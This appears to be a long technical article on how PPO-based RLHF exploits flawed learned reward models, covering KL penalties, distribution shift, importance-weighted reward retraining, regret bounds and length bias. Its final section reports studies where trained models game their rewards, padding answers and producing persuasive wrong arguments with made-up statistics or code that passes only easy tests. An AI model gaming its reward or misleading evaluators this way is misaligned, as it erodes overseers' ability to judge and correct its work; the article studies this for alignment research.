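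The share stops at 75% because beyond that point the divergence penalty grows faster than the reward. At 75%, the phrase has raised the average reward by 0.37, and the divergence of 2.4 nats carries a penalty of 0.24, for a net gain of 0.13. Using the phrase every time would raise the reward by 0.49, but the divergence would reach 3.9 nats and the penalty 0.39, reducing the net gain to 0.10.

An error that hardly matters on the reference model's responses can matter a great deal later. In the example, the phrase inflates the average score by only 0.01 at first, but by 0.38 at the optimum. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make the same point in a theoretical study, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. Because the policy depends on the exponential of the learned reward, mild errors where the reward is high can grow into large ones, even if the reward model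 is accurate on average. In their simplified setting, the gain from lowering $\beta$ has to be balanced against the growing harm from these errors.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the responses containing the phrase otherwise scored 0.2 points lower, the net advantage would be 0.3 and the phrase would reach only 29% at the same $\beta$. A phrase that tended to appear alongside high-scoring content would spread further than it would from its own reward alone.

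### Why a PPO run may end somewhere else

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which PPO reaches only approximately, if at all. Clipping slows progress towards that result but doesn't change it, because it limits how far the policy moves in each update, not in total. The clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient at the start of each update, so clipping doesn't change the initial direction. If using the phrase depends on a single token choice, 20 updates that each raise the phrase's probability by a fifth are enough to take it from 2% to 75%. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, theirs measured the distance from the policy just before the update, so it limited only the size of each step.

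Sampling also limits which features PPO can amplify. PPO's gradient is an average over tokens the policy has produced, so a feature that never appears in a batch gets no direct reinforcement, however highly the reward model would score it. For example, if a phrase occurs in one response in a million and adds 2 points to the reward, the optimal policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 would include it in 99.8% of responses. But in 100,000 sampled responses, there is only about a 10% chance that the phrase appears even once, so PPO would probably never reinforce it.

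This protection is incomplete. The same parameters produce all of the policy's responses, so reinforcing one phrase can make similar phrases more probable before the policy has used any of them. A policy may also reach an extreme feature in stages. Answers that end in five exclamation marks may be very rare at first, but they become more likely once most answers end in one.

Even a feature that appears during training may not reach its optimal frequency. In batches of 32 responses, a phrase that appears in 2% of responses is absent from about half the batches, so its early growth is slow and noisy. A run with few updates or a low learning rate may end while the phrase is still rare. The derivation also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every response independently, which a neural network cannot do. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes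 that PPO-style algorithms optimise surrogate objectives that only approximate the penalised objective.

Two policies trained against the same flawed reward model can behave quite differently, depending on how thoroughly each run optimises the score. Researchers examined the effect of more capable optimisers in simulated control tasks before they studied it closely in language models.

### Larger policies and sudden changes in behaviour

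In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote both the proxy and the true rewards by hand, so the experiments concern optimisation pressure rather than errors in a learned reward model. They used PPO for traffic and COVID-19, and other algorithms for the rest.

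In one study, researchers varied the size of the policy and value networks by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxy rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the drop was sudden and the policy adopted a noticeably different strategy. All four occurred in the tasks trained with PPO.

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller policy networks merged the cars, which slightly slowed highway traffic. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp so that the more numerous vehicles on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

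In the COVID-19 task, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but caused high political damage. The insulin result depends more on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was defined as the cost of treatment to a poorer patient.

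Measures of capability included training time and precision of control as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward. In a traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left the proxy roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward.

The proxies were not obviously bad, since they correlated positively with the true reward in all but one of the tasks, often strongly, across 30 runs of each policy tested. These correlations are compatible with the covariance identity because the runs also differed in random events that the policy could not control. For example, light traffic may raise both rewards, even if the actions that raise the proxy in any given traffic make commutes longer. Pooling a language model's responses across prompts can likewise hide a negative relationship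 between proxy and true reward within each prompt.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each of three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. The results show that extrapolating from smaller policies can fail, but they don't show how often language models undergo comparable shifts.

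Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives one reason for abrupt changes by proving that if several actions are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to another. Entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied behaviour, removes the jump but makes behaviour more random. Dymetman shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to this bonus when the reference model gives every response the same probability.

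If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.01, a policy with no penalty always produces the higher-scoring one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it produces that response 52.5% of the time. The penalty makes this probability rise gradually with the reward difference, though the rise is steeper when $\beta$ is smaller. Developers who check a model only occasionally might still see what looks like a sudden change, for example if the phrase in the earlier example went from 20% to 75% between checks.

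### When PPO leaves the policy largely unchanged

Some evidence suggests that PPO changes language models less than these examples imply. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on contested topics during supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed. The models were Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. Supervised fine-tuning used either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers.

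At each checkpoint, the researchers collected five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly and substantially. For example, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Subsequent preference training on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, though in their UltraFeedback results PPO raised support by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate action.

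Part of this stability comes from the data, in which preferred and rejected responses usually took similar positions and differed more in length, tone or writing style. Training on such pairs gives a reward model little signal for scoring one position above another, and the covariance identity predicts that a feature unrelated to the reward will not change. PPO would be more likely to amplify length and tone, but the study did not measure whether they changed.

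To provide a clearer signal, the researchers generated pairs of responses to 9,453 prompts, with one response supporting a position and the other opposing it. They always labelled the supporting response as preferred in one condition and the opposing response as preferred in the other. They compared PPO with DPO, which learns from preference pairs directly. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of the preferred position on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

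| Supervised data | Preferred position | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +53 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +8 | +46 |
| Alpaca | Support | +7 | +28 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +37 | +26 |

PPO barely changed the model trained on WildChat, even though the labels strongly favoured one position. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.05. When they varied the coefficient for this model, larger values kept the policy closer to its starting point.

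The penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the same coefficient, half a point of extra reward raised the phrase in the earlier example from 2% to 99.8% of responses at the optimum. The reward model may have scored the two positions almost equally, or training may have stopped far short of the optimum. PPO's learning rate was also only a twentieth of DPO's. Learning rates are not directly comparable across algorithms, but this gap makes it hard to attribute the difference to the algorithm alone.

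The Alpaca results do not fit the headline finding either. When the labels favoured opposition, PPO moved the model by 37 points on immigration, more than DPO did, and by 54 points on economic and social policy. A difference in sampling might explain this, since a model that mostly gives neutral answers offers PPO few opposing answers to reinforce, but the study did not test that. In its Alpaca results, the paper also reports identical changes for the Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on every topic. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to match by chance, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

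## Why the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes

Ibarz and others gave an early demonstration of the problem in Atari games, where the true reward is the score. They froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent from scratch to maximise its predictions. The predicted reward kept rising during training, while the actual game score collapsed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprints their graph of this result.

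Leike and colleagues explain that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models because no new feedback corrects the loopholes they find. A reward model that continues to be trained alongside the agent can adapt to the agent's current behavior. In the standard PPO stage for language models, the reward model stays frozen.

According to the same paper, a reward model with enough capacity and unlimited data from the right distribution could learn the correct reward, in the extreme case by storing every value in a lookup table. During PPO training, however, the right distribution keeps changing, because updating the policy changes the outputs that the reward model has to score.

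### The best fit depends on the policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this observation into a precise argument. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. With unlimited comparisons from the reference model, training finds the parameters $\phi^\circ$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. After $i$ updates, however, PPO has to score responses from a different policy $\pi_i$, for which the best parameters are $\phi^*$. By definition,

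$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

The two sides are generally equal only at the first update, when the policy is still the reference model. After that, more comparisons from the reference model bring the estimate closer to $\phi^\circ$, the wrong target, so the estimate is inconsistent. PPO computes its gradient from these parameters, so the gradient is generally inconsistent too, and training may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data and updates.

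To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that a response's quality depends only on its length, $l$, measured in standard deviations above the reference model's average, and that the true reward is $l - l^2/4$. Extra length helps until $l = 2$ and hurts after that. The reward model is misspecified because it can learn only a linear function of $l$. The policy's response lengths follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and training changes only their mean, $m$.

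The least-squares line for responses with mean length $m$ has a slope of $1 - m/2$. On the reference model's responses, where $m$ is 0, the slope is 1.

| Mean length $m$ | Average score from the original line | Average true reward | Pairs the original line ranks correctly | Slope of the best line at this $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 92% | 0.5 |
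| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 8% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.2% | −1 |

The original line ranks almost every pair of responses from the reference model correctly, but when the policy's mean length reaches 4, it ranks almost every pair from the policy wrongly. By then the score has risen by 4 points and the true reward has returned to its starting value. Fitting the line to more comparisons from the reference model would still give a slope of 1. A line refitted to the current policy's responses would stop rewarding length at $m = 2$, where the true reward peaks.

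The failure occurs only when the reward model is misspecified and the distribution shifts. If the reward model could learn curves, it would learn the true curve from unlimited reference-model data, and the same parameters would be best at every $m$. If the policy stayed at $m = 0$, the straight line would remain the best straight-line fit to the responses being scored. The reward model would still make errors, but no more than it made in training.

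### When comparisons are scarce

Preference data are limited, which causes a similar failure even when the reward model could represent the true reward exactly. Suppose a phrase that adds nothing to the true reward appears in one of every 1,000 responses from the reference model. Among 30,000 pairs, only about 60 contain it in one of the two responses. People's choices on those 60 pairs are partly random, so the estimated reward for the phrase has a standard error of about 0.26 points.

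An error of that size would hardly affect accuracy on held-out pairs, because so few of them contain the phrase. But if the error is positive and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05, the optimal policy has about 175 times the original odds of producing the phrase, which raises its frequency from 0.1% of responses to 15%. A language model can produce thousands of rare phrases, and some of them will have a positive error by chance.

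More data does help in this case. With 100 times as many pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.026 and the phrase appears in only 0.17% of responses. A developer who sees a policy exploit its reward model cannot easily tell whether the cause is too little data or misspecification. Too little data calls for more comparisons, while misspecification calls for a more flexible model or comparisons from a different distribution.

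### Giving old comparisons new weights

Ackermann and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of collecting fresh labels, so they kept the old comparisons and changed how much each one counts. Their method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy would generate a pair ten times as often as the reference model did, the pair counts ten times as much. The probability of the human choice cancels out of this ratio because a person's preference between two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them. Covariate shift is defined by this assumption that the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. The method also needs the reference model to give every possible response a nonzero probability, which language models do by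 construction.

With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss gives $\phi^*$ instead of $\phi^\circ$. In the length example, weighting the reference model's responses would then recover the correct slope at every $m$. But with limited data, a few pairs can dominate the average. In the same example, 30,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as 550 unweighted ones at $m = 2$, and about as much as four at $m = 3$.

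The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same weakness because it grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. To offset a maximum weight of $W$, a developer needs roughly $W^2$ times as many pairs. If each of the 100 tokens in a pair becomes just 5% more probable, the pair's weight is about 130, and offsetting it would require about 17,000 times as much data. The bound describes the worst case, but it shows why full importance weights are hard to use on long texts.

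In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, but this is impractical, so the researchers retrain it after every 100,000 sampled responses. At the same points, they restart the value function and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They move the reference because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and that region has changed.

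The first test of the method used an artificial task with a single prompt, where a response is a point in a square. The true reward was a surface with many ripples, and the reward model was a network with one hidden layer of four units, too small to reproduce it. The first reward model ranked pairs of points from the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as PPO moved the policy, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. With reweighting every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated. This test used the full weights, which are manageable in two dimensions.

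### Results on summaries and chat

In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced human labellers with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters. They used it to label about 278,000 pairs of responses from each starting model, and later to measure how often the trained policy's response beat the one supplied with the dataset. The main task was summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), and the other was responding to short chatbot requests. Pythia and Qwen are families of openly available language models.

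| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | DPO | PPO | PPO with correction, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
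| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row shows averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected version. Both versions trained on 300,000 sampled responses, so the gain of 10.7 points does not come from longer training. Every other row shows results from a single run. The correction helped in all six settings, though by only about three points on the chat task.

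Further checks on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia support the same conclusion. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with the correction. The corrected version also beat PPO with smaller sets of comparisons. Two extra rounds raised the win rate only slightly, to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Retraining the reward model lengthened the whole run from 549 to 653 minutes.

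Another method also retrains the reward model, but on the current policy's responses with artificial labels. It reached 57.1% on the first task, below plain PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

### What produced the improvement

The corrected version differs from PPO in several ways, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, using one seed:

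| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, restarting the value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, with the original reward model still in place. The KL penalty seems to have stopped PPO while higher scores still meant better summaries. If an inaccurate reward model had been holding PPO back, letting the policy move further from the data should have made the summaries worse. Moving the reference weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening it with a smaller coefficient, which improved PPO but did not match the full method.

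That leaves 4.2 points attributable to the retrained reward models. The difference is small for a comparison of single runs, since plain PPO scored 59.6% in this test and 64.4% in another on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

The importance weights can have contributed very little. Full weights would have varied too much, so the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times as likely to produce then gets a weight of about 1.1. In the main experiments, they also capped the ratio at 10 before applying this power, which limits the largest weight to 1.002. Weights can fall further below 1, but a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.9.

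If we ignore the cap, flattening the weights with exponent $\eta$ makes the data resemble samples from a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\eta}\,\pi_i^{\eta}$. With $\eta$ at 0.001, this blend is almost entirely the reference model. If PPO had reached the optimum for a $\beta$ of 0.05, the blend would be the optimal policy for a $\beta$ of 50. In the length example at $m = 3$, the flattened weights would change the slope from 1 to only 0.9985, but the correct slope is −0.5.

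Ackermann and colleagues say that for responses of 106 tokens this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio per token. An exact average would need an exponent between 0.005 and 0.009, depending on whether one counts the tokens of both responses or of one. They also tried exponents up to 0.03, and at 0.03 a ratio of $e^{100}$ would become a weight of 20. The summaries' win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% and did not trend upward with stronger correction.

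Another possibility is that retraining the reward model helps regardless of the importance weights. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random choices will share some errors and differ in others. If a policy has learned to exploit errors that only the first model makes, it loses that advantage when the second model replaces the first. The ablation did not include a version that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have separated this effect from the correction. The language-model results also do not include the retrained reward models' accuracy in ranking the current policy's responses. The mathematical argument about shift and misspecification holds regardless, and the two-dimensional task illustrates it, but the gains on summaries are weak evidence that importance weighting fixed the problem there.

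### How low training error can lead to high regret

Theorists usually measure the damage done by a reward model's errors as regret, the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one. According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy with large regret under distribution shift.

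Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and ordinary answers deserve 0.8, which the reward model scores correctly. One in 10,000 of the reference model's answers is a convincing fabrication that deserves 0 but gets a score of 1. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers is 0.0001, and only about one pair of its answers in 5,000 would contain a fabrication.

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimal policy fabricates in 0.5% of its answers and loses little true reward. With $\beta$ at 0.02, it fabricates in 69% of its answers, and the average true reward falls from 0.8 to 0.25. The reward model and its training error are the same in both cases.

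Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows when this cannot happen. They measure the shift with a coverage coefficient. When the prompts stay the same, it is

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

with the average inside the root also running over prompts. The coefficient is 1 if the policy has not moved, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that were rare in the training data. The gap between proxy reward and true reward on the policy's own responses is then at most $C$ times the square root of the mean squared training error.

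In the fabrication example, the square root of the error is 0.01. At the larger $\beta$, the coefficient is about 1.1, which limits the gap to 0.011. At the smaller $\beta$, the coefficient is about 69, which limits it to 0.69. The actual gap at the smaller $\beta$ equals this limit, so the bound is as tight as it can be in such cases.

Regret is bounded if the training data cover both the trained policy and the best policy. Suppose the reward model overrates the trained policy by at most 0.02 and underrates the best policy by at most 0.03. If training finds the policy with the highest penalised score, its regret, the gap between its penalised true reward and the best policy's, is at most 0.05. Regret is therefore guaranteed to be low when the training error is small compared with the inverse of both coverage coefficients.

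This guarantee is hard to use for language models. Tang and colleagues define the training error against the true reward, which they acknowledge developers usually cannot observe from preference labels. The coefficients for independent changes also multiply together. Raising one phrase from 2% of responses to 75%, as in the earlier example, gives a coefficient of 5.3. Ten independent changes of that size give a coefficient of nearly 18 million, which is so large that the bound no longer limits the error.

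Changes in the prompts also raise the coefficient. If coding questions made up 5% of the prompts that labellers saw but make up 20% of those in use, the coefficient is already 1.2 before PPO has changed anything. Tang and colleagues show that the total coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses, so developers can check which shift is larger and collect comparisons to address it.

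The KL penalty can also be weaker than it appears. Training code estimates the penalty from the log-probability ratios of sampled responses and often clips extreme values to keep training stable. This is separate from PPO's own clipping. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the code clips log-ratios at 10, a response with a log-ratio of 30 receives a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1.5, and making that response more probable does not increase its penalty. More samples do not reduce the resulting error, although a lower clipping threshold does reduce noise in the estimate.

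### The cost of a weaker penalty

The theoretical study by Higuchi and colleagues, introduced earlier for its result on exponential weighting, quantifies the downside of lowering $\beta$ when data are limited. It represents each prompt and response as a list of normally distributed numbers. The true reward follows a single-index model, meaning that it depends on those numbers only through their projection onto one hidden direction. The reward is a polynomial function of that projection and has a maximum. A two-layer network learns the direction first and then the shape of the polynomial. A large enough network can fit the polynomial as closely as desired, so the errors come from limited data and network size, not from permanent misspecification.

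Higuchi and colleagues weight each training example by the exponential of its observed reward divided by $\beta$. These are the importance weights for the optimal policy, apart from noise in the observations, so the network learns most from the region the policy will move into. They then bound the difference in true reward between a target policy and the policy that the learned reward produces.

One term in this bound represents error from limited samples. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, this term is proportional to $\beta^{-1.375}$ and to the sample size to the power −0.25. Halving $\beta$ makes the term 2.6 times as large, and offsetting that takes about 45 times as many samples. These figures leave out a coverage factor that can also grow as $\beta$ falls. Because this is an upper bound, actual errors may grow more slowly.

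The bound gets worse if the weights come from an earlier learned reward instead of observed rewards. These weights can concentrate on a narrow region that the earlier model happened to score highly, which leaves few effective samples and magnifies errors in that region. Ackermann and colleagues' unflattened weights would carry the same risk because they come from a policy that PPO trained on an earlier reward model.

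Strong weighting can also mislead the network early in training. Before it has found the hidden direction, a very small $\beta$ can make it learn from a few misleading high-reward examples. The analysis therefore supports starting with a larger $\beta$ and lowering it once the network has learned the features. The analysis assumes noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, perfect policy optimisation and a restriction that excludes extreme inputs, so its exponents are not predictions for language models.

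### A mismatch that exists before PPO starts

The shift discussed so far grows as PPO changes the policy. But developers often train a reward model on responses from other models, so the preference data differ from the reference model's responses even before PPO starts. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that this initial mismatch explains a pessimistic result about users with different preferences.

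Distortion, a term from social choice theory, here means the best achievable average usefulness across users divided by the average that the trained policy achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumed that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own scores. It found that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with a parameter for how sharply people's choices respond to differences in usefulness. The paper writes this parameter as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

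Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF with clipped rewards. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows only in proportion to the sharpness parameter times $B$, up to logarithmic factors. $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the preference data and its probability under the reference model. If the ratio never exceeds 20, $B$ is about 3. When the preference data and the reference model have the same distribution of responses, RLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion up to a constant factor.

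A single score cannot represent users who disagree, so the reward model in this setting is misspecified. The result therefore fits Ackermann and colleagues' argument that misspecification does most harm when the distributions also differ. It is also more reassuring than the coverage bound, because $B$ depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so squaring a ratio of 1,000 only doubles the logarithm.

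According to the non-technical summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss from a mismatch is unavoidable but relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Long responses can easily produce extreme ratios. If the probabilities under the reference model and the model behind the preference data differ by a factor of 1.5 on each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $B$ is at least 40. Generating the responses for labelling with the reference model avoids this initial mismatch, but the policy will still move away from those responses once PPO begins.

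## What language models did when trained on flawed rewards

When training changes how a language model behaves, the new behaviour is usually easier to see than its cause. To attribute the behaviour to a flawed reward, researchers have to show that it earned higher reward and that it didn't simply make the answers better. Published cases differ greatly in how well they establish this. Some are controlled experiments with PPO and a learned reward model. Others come from OpenAI's investigations of its own products, and the company has revealed little about how it trained them.

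### Longer answers

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length. They trained reward models on three public datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, with labels from people.
- Stack has technical answers from the website Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 pairs.
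- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so nobody had to choose between them.

The researchers then used PPO to train versions of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They grouped the answers from before and after PPO by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens. If PPO improves answers in ways other than length, the average reward should rise within each group. If it only makes answers longer, the answers move into groups with higher rewards, but the average within each group stays the same.

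| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the rise that remains at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. That estimate is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained many answers from both models. But even when tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12 kept the average answer at 120 tokens, only 15.1% of the gain was unrelated to length. The higher share on Stack may partly be because its answers were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

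The preference data favoured longer responses only mildly. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, according to the first version of Singhal and colleagues' paper. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

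The WebGPT reward model probably relied on length because it had learned little else. Its accuracy was 61.5%, only about six points better than always choosing the longer response. During training, the pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence were overwhelmingly ones where people preferred the longer response. Its confident mistakes were mostly pairs where they preferred the shorter one. In the earlier regression example, a noisier reading of quality likewise led to a larger weight on length.

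Singhal and colleagues got more direct evidence of the cause by removing pairs from the data until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and they won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO.

The same change worked less well elsewhere. The balanced WebGPT reward model was only 52.6% accurate, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62, so an excess of long preferred responses cannot fully explain it. The correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues describe could account for the rest.

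### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answers said:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's language models, compared the resulting answers with those from the model before PPO. The table shows how often each method won.

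| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, the length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The learned reward had a small advantage when the annotators compared the two sets of answers directly. Answers from models trained on length alone won 43% of those comparisons on Stack and 48% on the other two datasets.

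Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as judges may favour long answers, but this cannot explain every result in the table. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens but won less often than the shorter answers from length-only PPO, which averaged 118 tokens.

The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. The formula for the optimal policy supports only part of this explanation. If the reward depends only on length, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for equally long answers to the same prompt. The penalty therefore prevents padding from displacing better answers of the same length, but it doesn't make those answers more descriptive.

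The advantage over the longest of eight answers must therefore come from a different mix of lengths or from PPO not reaching the optimum. PPO probably didn't reach it on WebGPT, because answers averaged 118 tokens, well below the target of 156, which the starting model could easily reach.

Singhal and colleagues note that people may legitimately prefer longer answers when they contain more information, and that the longer outputs in their experiments were often more useful. In such cases, rewarding length helps until the extra text stops adding information.

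The group comparison shows where the reward came from but not whether the answers improved, so it cannot separate useful length from padding. A better test would have people compare a full answer with a padded version of a shorter one. No people judged the trained models' answers in this study. It also used small models and public datasets, so its percentages may not apply to larger commercial systems.

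### Convincing wrong answers

Longer answers are easy to notice, but if training makes wrong answers more convincing, the people checking them may conclude that the model has improved. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, QuALITY, the policy read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the second, APPS, it had to write a program that passed every test for a programming problem, with 34 tests on average. The policies were 7-billion-parameter models that the researchers had first trained on example answers.

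Wen and colleagues used PPO with three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The third reward, for programming, came from an automated grader that checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people in a pilot study checked programs, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

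The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the reading answers, and 10 students who could program in Python to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and did not know whether the model had produced it before or after PPO. The table shows the results for 250 questions per task.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after PPO | Wrong outputs accepted before and after PPO |
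|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose in all three cases, but Wen and colleagues found little improvement in correctness. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed.

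The evaluators on the reading task were not very reliable to begin with. They had three minutes, far too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so they relied heavily on the model's argument. Before PPO, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After PPO, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

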